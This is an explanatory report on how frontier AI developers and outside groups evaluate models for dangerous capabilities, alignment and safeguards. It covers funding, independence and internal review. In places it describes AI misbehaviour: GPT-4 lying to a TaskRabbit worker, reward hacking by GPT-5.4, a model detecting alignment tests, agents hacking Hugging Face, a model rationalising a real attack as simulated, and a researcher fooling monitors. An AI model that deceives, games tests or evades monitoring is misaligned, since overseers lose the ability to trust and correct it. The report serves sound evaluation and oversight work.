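# In-House and External Safety Evaluation at Frontier AI Developers

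## What safety evaluations are and who carries them out

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous properties, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon or a tendency to deceive the people it works for. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. They run safety evaluations during training and again before release, and report some of the results in a system card, a document published with the model. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happened inside these companies in November 2026. Contractors, non-profit groups and government institutes carry out the rest.

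Who evaluates a model matters because a developer that tests its own model also decides what counts as passing and earns money from the release. External evaluators have less to gain from a good result, but they usually know less about the model and depend on the developer for access.

### Three kinds of test

The basic distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes.

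A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities worth testing for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, in which a model escapes a controlled environment and keeps copies of itself running elsewhere. In one test of self-proliferation, described in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI gave GPT-4o access to a cloud computing account and asked it to set up an open-source language model there. GPT-4o never succeeded in 100 trials of this and similar tasks, though it completed some intermediate steps.

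An alignment evaluation measures whether a model tends to act against the intentions of its developer or user. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one that Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in such tests, ran on GPT-5.5. Apollo wrote scenarios in which high scores might lead OpenAI to remove knowledge from the model or block its release, and checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging. GPT-5.5 kept answering correctly, but in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it took the exercise for an alignment test. This makes its correct answers much weaker evidence that it would not sandbag, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

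A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring prevent misuse. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards of the same model against requests for help with hacking. Its experts found a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

Shevlane and colleagues counted resistance to malicious users as part of alignment, while OpenAI now treats safeguard performance as a separate claim. The separation is useful because testers measure capability best on a version without refusals, and safeguards on the version that users will get, so they can infer little about one from a result for the other. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Capability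 results therefore determine how strong the safeguards and the evidence of alignment need to be.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer first describes the threat, including who the attacker is, what the attacker already knows, and where a model's help would make a difference. It uses this description to set a threshold, the level of capability at which it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI's biology tests assess "novice uplift", meaning how far the model moves a motivated beginner towards competent execution, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends fixing the threshold at the design stage, in terms that let experts agree afterwards on whether a model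 has crossed it. Otherwise a developer can look at the score first and set the threshold just above it.

The developer's staff largely control this step. The threshold comes from the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Biosecurity specialists can help describe the threat, and an external evaluator may compare the results with its own threshold, but the developer need not act on that threshold.

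Next, biologists look for the part of the work where an amateur would get stuck and write questions or exercises about it, for instance on laboratory protocols. This is easy to get wrong, because a quiz about pathogens may measure little more than general microbiology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls for enough scenarios to cover different agents and attackers, and for large enough samples of participants. Anyone with the expertise can do this work, inside or outside the developer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, has its own Virology Capabilities Test, and results from it supplemented OpenAI's in-house tests of GPT-5.

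The testers then take a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a given point in its training. Ideally, they also test a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained further to answer every request, including harmful ones. Without it, they may mistake a refusal for a lack of capability. A model that refuses to explain a protocol may still be able to explain it to an attacker who gets past the refusal.

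Only the developer can supply these versions, because it alone holds the model's parameters. Until recently, outsiders often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, as Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In-house teams can start far earlier. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests on weaker predecessor models before a big training run, and then at regular intervals during it. Outsiders don't need the developer's help to test open-weight models, whose parameters are public. METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own, marks its evaluations of the DeepSeek and Qwen models with "no company involvement" on its *Featured Research* page.

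The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. Testers vary the prompts, add tools, let the model retry failed steps, or train it further on specialist material. They also decide how much computation to use, which can change the result considerably. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the token budget in a test of hacking skill from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. A failed attempt therefore shows only that the model failed with those tools and that budget. Both in-house and external testers can do this work. In-house testers know the model better and can usually use more computation, though UK AISI, an external tester, had a large budget in this test.

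Scoring multiple-choice questions is mechanical, but open-ended biology questions need experts to judge whether an answer would have helped. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a model can earn points through a loophole in the task (reward hacking), refuse without anyone noticing, or repeat an answer it saw in training. METR found reward hacking when it tested GPT-5.4. The raw results implied that the model could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded the successes that came from reward hacking. External evaluators can score as well as the developer's own staff if they see the transcripts. For alignment tests, they also need the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers.

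The developer then compares the score with the threshold. If the score is well below it, the developer considers the biology question settled for now. If the score crosses it, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before a release decision. Outsiders may check the comparison and publish their doubts, but the developer decides whether to release, delay or retrain the model. Shevlane and colleagues imagined that in a mature system an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run. They also expected testing to continue after release, because users find unforeseen uses and developers keep updating their models.

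### Four arrangements

People use "third-party testing" to describe almost any testing that a developer's employees did not do alone. It helps to look at who designs the test and who draws the conclusion.

In an in-house evaluation, the developer's employees run the tests and interpret the results. Shevlane and colleagues held that nothing can replace this work, since internal researchers know how the company built the model and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. They suggested that internal testers be somewhat independent of the teams that build the model and report directly to the company's leaders. An evaluation is still in-house if someone else built the tests, as long as the developer runs them and interprets the results. OpenAI did both for GPT-4o when it used engineering tasks built by METR, and the model passed none of the ten trials.

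In commissioned evaluations, the developer pays outsiders and directs their work. For GPT-4, OpenAI contracted cybersecurity experts to test whether the model could find and exploit software flaws. They found that it could explain some flaws but did poorly at building attacks. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents these findings in OpenAI's own words. The experts supplied knowledge that the company may have lacked, but OpenAI decided what their findings meant for the release.

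An external evaluator reaches its own judgement. Payment alone does not determine whether an organisation counts as external. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation that never depends on the result, and some decline it. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments but takes free access and tokens from the companies, and it has acknowledged that these give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, proposes criteria for independence. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no significant other business with the developer, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and not be owned or governed by developers. OpenAI's 2025 contract terms are hard to reconcile with full editorial control because they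 let the company review and approve what an assessor publishes. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy.

Government evaluation is outside testing by a public body. The two best-known examples are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists the two institutes separately from "independent third party labs such as METR and Apollo". The distinction makes sense because a state has its own interests and has knowledge, especially about weapons, that no private group can have. Both institutes have tested OpenAI's models through partnerships with the company. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says their work on capabilities and biological-misuse safeguards led to concrete improvements in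 its systems. Although this is the tested company's own account, it suggests that OpenAI acted on what the institutes found.

### What developers ask of outsiders

Developers have their own vocabulary for all this, and it cuts across the four arrangements. OpenAI distinguishes three forms of third-party assessment.

1. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods and arrives at its own claim about a model. For GPT-5 such teams examined long autonomous tasks, scheming (covertly working against the developer), the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, and some of them also got versions with fewer safeguards or direct access to the chain of thought.
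2. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the developer tested and recommend changes without repeating the tests, as they did for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.
3. In probing by subject-matter experts, specialists try out the model on problems from their own field and fill in structured surveys. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel worked through biological scenarios of its own devising on a helpful-only model and scored how much the answers would help a novice compared with an expert.

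The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, sorts outside assessment by purpose instead. It names confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors can rerun the tests, review the methods, or examine the whole argument from evidence to safety conclusion. A rerun requires a nearly identical model and full documentation, which are hard to get, and a review on paper cannot catch mistakes made while running the tests. Robustness means investigating the same question with different methods, either through an evaluator's own tests or through attempts to break the safeguards. If two teams reach the same answer this way, it deserves more trust. Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff for its internal assessment.

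OpenAI's list fits the Frontier Model Forum's fairly well. Independent evaluations serve robustness, methodology reviews serve confirmation, and expert probing is mostly supplementation. The Forum describes supplementation as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity, so expert probing is closer to commissioned work than the label "third-party assessment" suggests. A biologist who scores answers for a developer's own report has improved the report, but nobody outside the company has yet judged whether its conclusion is right. A system card that lists such biologists beside METR can give readers the impression that the biologists have judged the conclusion.

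### From ARC Evals to September 2026

METR began as ARC Evals, a small project that Beth Barnes ran inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023. The team tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, meaning survive on a server, obtain money and make more copies of itself. They put the model in a loop in which it proposed an action, a program carried the action out, and the model saw the result. They simulated any step that could do real harm. If the model wrote an email, for example, a researcher intercepted it and replied in the recipient's place, as ARC Evals explained on its early homepage. GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating. However, ARC could neither fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) nor test the final version, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that a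 reliable judgement would have required both.

In a famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the errand platform TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) corrects the popular version using ARC's fuller report. The researchers had provided the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring a worker, though the model came up with the false excuse itself.

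ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave its parent organisation, and in December it became a standalone nonprofit called METR, according to METR's list of updates. It later piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Pressure for closer scrutiny grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Apollo Research argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work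 with an independent auditor or evaluator.

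## The evaluation teams inside the developers

Developers publish a good deal about their tests but very little about the people who run them. The most useful recent source is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine developers. In a survey, the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also asked the companies to name every team that works mainly on technical safety research, describe its mission and say how many technical staff it has.

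### Teams and reporting lines

The table combines the survey answers, the panel's comments and, for OpenAI, the company's account of how it decides on a release.

| Developer | Teams named | Who acts on their findings | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment Science, Interpretability, Frontier Red Team, Safeguards | No answer in the survey | None given |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems (led by Johannes Heidecke) and Alignment (led by Mia Glaese), with subteams for preparedness, dangerous-capability evaluations, alignment evaluations and anti-scheming | Safety Advisory Group, then company leaders | None given |
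| Google DeepMind | Question left blank | Unclear to the panel who could halt a release | None given |
| Meta | A combined Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment team, and an AI Security team | No answer in the survey | None given |
| xAI | No survey response | Unknown | None given |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Not among the nine developers graded | Unknown | None given |

OpenAI has published the clearest account of how test results lead to deployment decisions, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU rules. Before a release, OpenAI runs tests that it can repeat at scale. It fixes in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new risk tier. Low scores can help rule the tier out. Because high scores don't prove that the model has reached it, OpenAI also considers evidence that takes more work to gather, such as attacks by human experts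 or third-party tests, and forms what it calls a holistic judgement. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, assesses the proposed deployment and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders can override the group, a power that the Future of Life Institute recommends removing.

Anthropic has publicly described its evaluation teams' tasks in more detail than their reporting lines. In its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the Safeguards team tests models on topics covered by the company's usage policy, which prohibits uses such as fraud and incitement to violence. The Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Science team publish research on emerging risks, such as AI systems that do AI research on their own. The Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews Anthropic's risk assessments.

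Meta's survey answer suggests that one team handles both dangerous-capability and alignment evaluations, though a team's name is weak evidence of how it divides its work. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and urged the company to build one. The lack of evidence may be partly because xAI did not complete the 2026 survey, though it had completed the one for the previous edition, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

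Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company to give a headcount, reporting more than ten technical staff in its Safety Center. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published half a year earlier, it had reported 20 to 30 people across three teams. The two answers cover different teams, so they don't show whether Z.ai cut its staff. Headcounts from the other developers wouldn't show how many evaluators they employ either, because the survey question also covers people who study a model's internal computations or develop ways to supervise it. Many of them may never run a safety evaluation. Outsiders therefore can't compare the size of these companies' evaluation staff with that of METR or UK AISI.

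### What inside access makes possible

In-house evaluators can start earlier than outsiders and retest a model whenever a colleague changes it. OpenAI writes in its framework that it may assess risk throughout a model's life, and may run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release. To retest a model after such a change, outsiders would need the new version from the developer and time to repeat their work.

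The head start also matters because a company's own staff use a model before the public does. OpenAI said in the same survey that outsiders had completed their safety tests only after broad internal deployment, when many teams in the company already had the model for normal use. If the model had sabotaged research or attacked internal systems then, only OpenAI's own tests and monitoring would have been in place to catch it.

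Some models never reach the public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report an unreleased "Model 2" that is more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders can test such a model only if Anthropic gives them access.

A developer can also train a model further to see how dangerous it could become. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it on harmful material. OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way on biological and cyber tasks, but for GPT-5.5 it tested helpful-only versions instead. It reasoned that attackers can reach GPT-5.5 only through OpenAI's platform and don't have the parameters needed to retrain it. This is a sensible argument about misuse, but it assumes that the parameters stay secret. If someone stole them, tests like those on gpt-oss would better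 show how an attacker would proceed.

Further training can also be used to check the evaluations themselves. Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits its behaviour for signs of misalignment. To test these audits, it trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making damaging changes to code. Because the researchers know which models they have corrupted, they can tell when an audit has missed one. With an ordinary model, they could not tell whether a clean result meant that the model was safe or that the audit had failed. Anthropic called the work preliminary. The three models were also overt saboteurs, so an audit that caught all of them might still miss a model that hides its aims.

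Insiders can also read what models did in real use. OpenAI described a system that monitors its internal coding agents, models that write and run code for its staff. The system reviews the agents' full conversations, including their chain of thought, the tools they used and the results, and alerts staff to actions that may go against a user's intent or company policy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on internal pilot use, in which employees worked with the model before release, and another on the company's review of the training data.

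External evaluators usually have to simulate the conditions inside an AI company. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from UK AISI, describes methods for simulating how a model might behave when it helps with safety research at such a company. Simulation lets testers set up situations that rarely occur in practice. However, a model may notice that a simulated situation is artificial, which is not a problem with logs of real use.

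Developers also get evidence about misuse from public usage. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) presents cases of attackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and tries to estimate how much speed, scale and depth the model added to their operations. Unlike laboratory tests, which can show that a model is able to help an attacker, these cases show what attackers did with it. They don't include attackers Anthropic didn't notice, so they can't show how common misuse is.

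### Anthropic's internal reviewers

A developer can have one in-house team check another's conclusions. The best-documented example is the review in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when the work began, would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues judged this risk to be very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection.

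Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for the Alignment Stress-Testing team. They saw evidence beyond what the report presents, and the report went through several rounds of revision with them and with METR, the external reviewer. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account by the people who wrote the report, says the team had access to all the information they had, checked the facts, reanalysed many of the results and in effect wrote a critique.

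The reviewers endorsed the assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The drafting and the work with both review teams led Anthropic to revise its account of how sabotage might happen and to change model training so that the models' written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor. These changes are better evidence that the review mattered than the reviewers' agreement with the conclusion, since reviewers from the same company might have agreed anyway. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and they published with some disagreements unresolved.

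The team was separate from the one that wrote the report, but both worked for Anthropic. That separation helps guard against a writer's attachment to an argument. It does less to guard against assumptions that most people at a company share, or against the company's interest in a favourable result. As one safeguard, METR received an unredacted draft of the internal review, so it could have noticed if Anthropic had later pressed its reviewers to soften a criticism.

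The stakes were also low. Anthropic (2025) had already determined that Opus 4 did not reach the capability threshold at which its policy required such a report, so the conclusion could not block a release. The exercise showed that the reviewers could criticise the report, but it didn't test whether they could stop a launch the company wanted.

Risk reports have since become a regular part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the Stress-Testing team still has a role in them. For the reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and on Mythos Preview, a later model, the team could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public versions. Anthropic also asked all reviewers to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. Without these checks, a company reporting on itself could delete an embarrassing passage and call it a security risk. METR (2026) again received a draft of the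 internal review for Opus 4.6.

### Commissioned work inside in-house results

Staff teams produce some in-house results with outside help. In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial to measure whether Claude would help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Contractors took part and a consulting firm did the grading, but Anthropic published the result in its own system card. The Future of Life Institute summarised the method.

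Anthropic recruited the participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and compared groups of 8 to 10 people. Each participant had up to two days to draft a comprehensive acquisition plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps of acquisition. The difference between the groups' scores is an estimate of the model's uplift over the internet alone.

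This design measures how much a model helps a person, which a quiz for the model cannot show. A model may know the facts and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask, or it may help a great deal by organising information that is already public.

The trial's small size limits what it can show. In a group of eight, one participant who scores 40 points above the others raises the group's average by 5 points. If that person is in the group with Claude, the trial overstates how much the model helps, and if they are in the control group, it understates the danger. The participants also wrote plans without trying to carry them out. A convincing plan may fail when a supplier asks for a licence, and a real attacker could spend far longer than two days on it.

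Having Deloitte grade the plans instead of Anthropic removed one source of bias. But a grader who applies a rubric doesn't decide whether it covers the right steps, or what difference between the groups should count as alarming. The institute names no outside partner for the design or the conclusion, so Anthropic was presumably responsible for both.

Anthropic did more on human uplift trials than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute recorded no such trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). In December 2025, however, the institute listed the absence of a human uplift trial in Anthropic's latest round of risk assessments as a step backwards.

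OpenAI also pays for outside expertise. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had paid private consultants for some of the outside testing of o3, one of its reasoning models. The next table shows who did each part of Anthropic's trial and of three tests of OpenAI models, including the UK AISI safeguard test of GPT-5.5.

| Test | Designed by | Carried out by | Graded by | Interpreted by |
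|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's acquisition trial | Presumably Anthropic | Anthropic, with participants from SepalAI and Mercor | Deloitte | Anthropic |
| Engineering tasks for GPT-4o | METR | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Biology scenarios for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | A panel of experts | The panel | The panel | OpenAI |
| Safeguard test of GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, using malicious requests from OpenAI | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI |

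Outsiders did a large part of the work in all four cases, but only UK AISI drew its own conclusion. Even its test was not wholly independent, because OpenAI supplied the malicious requests and so influenced which kinds of misuse the institute looked at.

System cards show some of the involvement of external evaluators. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has sections for UK AISI and Apollo Research, separate from the alignment tests its staff ran, so readers can see which external evaluators took part. Contractors' work is harder to recognise when it goes into a score that the developer presents as its own. To make that work visible, the developer would need to name whoever wrote the questions, chose the participants and set the rubric.

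### Whether a developer can check itself

The argument for in-house teams is strongest where the alternative is no test at all. Nobody outside the company can currently examine every training run or monitor every coding agent its staff use. In-house evaluators can also report a problem to the colleagues who can fix it while the model is still changing. An outside report that arrives a week before release may be more credible, but by then the company has fewer easy ways to respond.

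A holistic judgement lets OpenAI decide how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, so the company could end up confirming the conclusion it prefers. But a fixed pass mark would be worse if the test measured the wrong thing. OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Such decisions lead to costly safeguards, so self-interest alone doesn't easily explain them. However, they don't show how OpenAI would decide if caution meant cancelling a major product.

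Competition makes that harder case more likely. According to the 2026 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. An in-house team can still report that a model is too dangerous, but its employer has promised less about how it will respond.

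Inside access also helps only if somebody uses it. In 2026 Anthropic's models caused security incidents during the company's own evaluations, the earliest of them in April. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic took about three months to notice the incidents, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The company had the transcripts all along but began to review them only on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure two days earlier.

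In a second lapse, Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical misuse did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so reviewers could find problems only by going back to the raw transcripts.

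These cases undermine the idea that a company will find its own mistakes because it has the data. The people who set up a system tend to check the parts they already suspect, and it takes someone with both access and different suspicions to look elsewhere. The cases do not show that outsiders would have done better. Anthropic itself published the figures on the contractor platforms, and an external evaluator who tested Claude through the ordinary interface could hardly have discovered a faulty setting on a different system.

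Developers have ways to bring in outside experts but do not always use them. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, could have asked for an external review of the August 2026 risk report but did not. He thought it should at least do so next time. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it "may" seek input from external experts, which lets the company decide when to do so.

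## Independent evaluation organisations: staff, money and expertise

Developers that want outside experts have few organisations to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws on independent checks of AI companies, told NPR that there are a few dozen worldwide. The table covers eight of the best known.

| Organisation | Main expertise | Legal form | Leading developers it has worked with |
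|---|---|---|---|
| METR | What AI agents can do on their own, and whether developers could lose control of them | Nonprofit | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon |
| Apollo Research | Scheming | Public benefit corporation | Every frontier developer, by its own account |
| SecureBio | Virology and other biology relevant to weapons | Nonprofit | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Irregular | Hacking and the security of AI systems | Company | OpenAI, Anthropic |
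| Transluce | Tools for inspecting how models behave | Nonprofit | OpenAI |
| Redwood Research | Keeping control of models that may be misaligned | Nonprofit | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Goodfire | Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations | Public benefit corporation | Anthropic, as an investor |
| Faculty | Applied AI and safety testing | Company | OpenAI |

Independent evaluation organisations are small. METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. Apollo Research said in a 2026 job advertisement that it had about 35 people. SecureBio spent $4.3 million in 2024, according to Kindora's *SECUREBIO INC*, a profile based on tax filings.

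Apollo has changed the most. In January 2026 it left the charity that had housed it and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its tests was growing and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y provided the first capital for a product business. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first to hold the seat.

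The companies in the table have commercial ties of their own. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Accenture, a consulting firm with business ties to Anthropic, agreed in January 2026 to buy Faculty.

### Who pays for the work

Money and resources reach evaluators in three main ways: donors give grants, developers pay fees, and developers provide free access to their models.

METR relies on donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI. It also earns a small amount from advising the European AI Office. According to its tax filing for 2024, available through ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR had revenue of $13.6 million, of which 99.7% came from contributions and none from fees for services. It spent $8.2 million that year, about half of it on salaries.

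In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Donors may pay this out over several years, but even spread over five years it would come to about $14 million a year, slightly more than METR's entire income in 2024.

METR has also become stricter about its donors. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier developers.

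Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they would in more established industries, and says it generally asks for the market rate for its work. It refuses any payment that depends on an evaluation's result and accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it.

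SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no money for others, and discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. Most of its traceable funding comes from foundations. Grantable's *Securebio Inc* lists $4.6 million in grants for 2023 and 2024, of which Good Ventures gave the most, $1.9 million.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors. Some decline, but they still need the company's cooperation to test unreleased models. If a developer stopped cooperating, METR would lose its free access and tokens, and Apollo would lose both its access and its fees. The main practical difference is that METR could still pay its staff, which makes it easier for METR to publish something a developer dislikes.

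*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence by distinguishing who designs an evaluation from who controls the money, computing power and model access it needs. It counts a grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. It counts credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. By this measure, METR's funding is fairly secure, but its access to unreleased models is not.

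Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. Evaluators who designed tests but did not control the resources achieved at most partial independence. This result follows partly from the framework's definition of independence, which includes being able to criticise a provider without risking access. The African projects also had far less money than METR, but more funding would not secure access to an unreleased model that its developer refuses to share.

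Apollo's product business creates a further conflict, because a developer could become both a customer and a subject of evaluation. Apollo sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents and can block their actions, and its first target customers are companies at the frontier of building or using such agents. Apollo keeps its product team separate from its research, but the norms it published before setting up that team do not mention product sales. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposed conditions for embedded evaluators rule out significant other business with the developer, so a large Watcher contract would be hard to reconcile with them.

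### Who holds the expertise

Outside specialists have much of the knowledge about threats such as biological weapons, but only the developer knows in detail how it trained a model. In-house and external evaluators are both skilled at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's capabilities.

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 shows what knowledge of biological threats adds to an evaluation. Three of its scientists, who had doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning the model. For example, they gave it a set of samples and a research aim and asked it to propose experiments. SecureBio reports that the proposal largely matched a real, then unpublished study. The model could not have copied the plan from a published paper, and only someone who knew of the study could have noticed the match.

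This kind of judgement has become more important as models have overtaken experts on written tests. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, and outperformed every human expert who had taken it. Once a model scores above the human range, evaluators can infer little from a higher score about whether an attacker would succeed.

Similarly, in a later test, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards set a record on a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that the model had found a known method that would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. Without that context, a reader could easily mistake the record for evidence of a new route to a weapon.

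Developers can hire experts or use their tests. The online profile *SecureBio* describes several automated tests that SecureBio helped develop and Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. One of these, a set of long virology tasks, also involved Deloitte and Signature Science.

Outsiders also bring hacking expertise. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of an AI model trying to evade the company's monitoring. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught a model planning such an attack almost immediately if they could read its reasoning, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

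Elicitation is a more general skill, and evaluators acquire it by testing many models. In a recruitment notice, Apollo Research told engineers they would run a round of tests every couple of weeks on models from several major developers. This work gives them a basis for comparison that a developer's staff, who mostly work with their company's models, may lack.

Developers and evaluators can share what they know. OpenAI suggested ways for SecureBio to get the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. But an evaluator usually cannot tell whether the developer has shared its best techniques.

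Outsiders find it much harder to learn how a model was trained. Barnes wrote that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models and built their safeguards. To judge those arguments, METR needs people who follow the newest safety research and could work for the developers instead.

Even expert evaluators have to rely on what a company tells them. In its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR judged that monitoring the written reasoning of advanced models was likely to work. It based this partly on its own experiments and partly on information from the companies, including statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If such a statement were wrong, readable reasoning would be weaker evidence of what a model was doing. METR's experiments partly guard against this, but they can't replace the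 training records.

### Careers that cross

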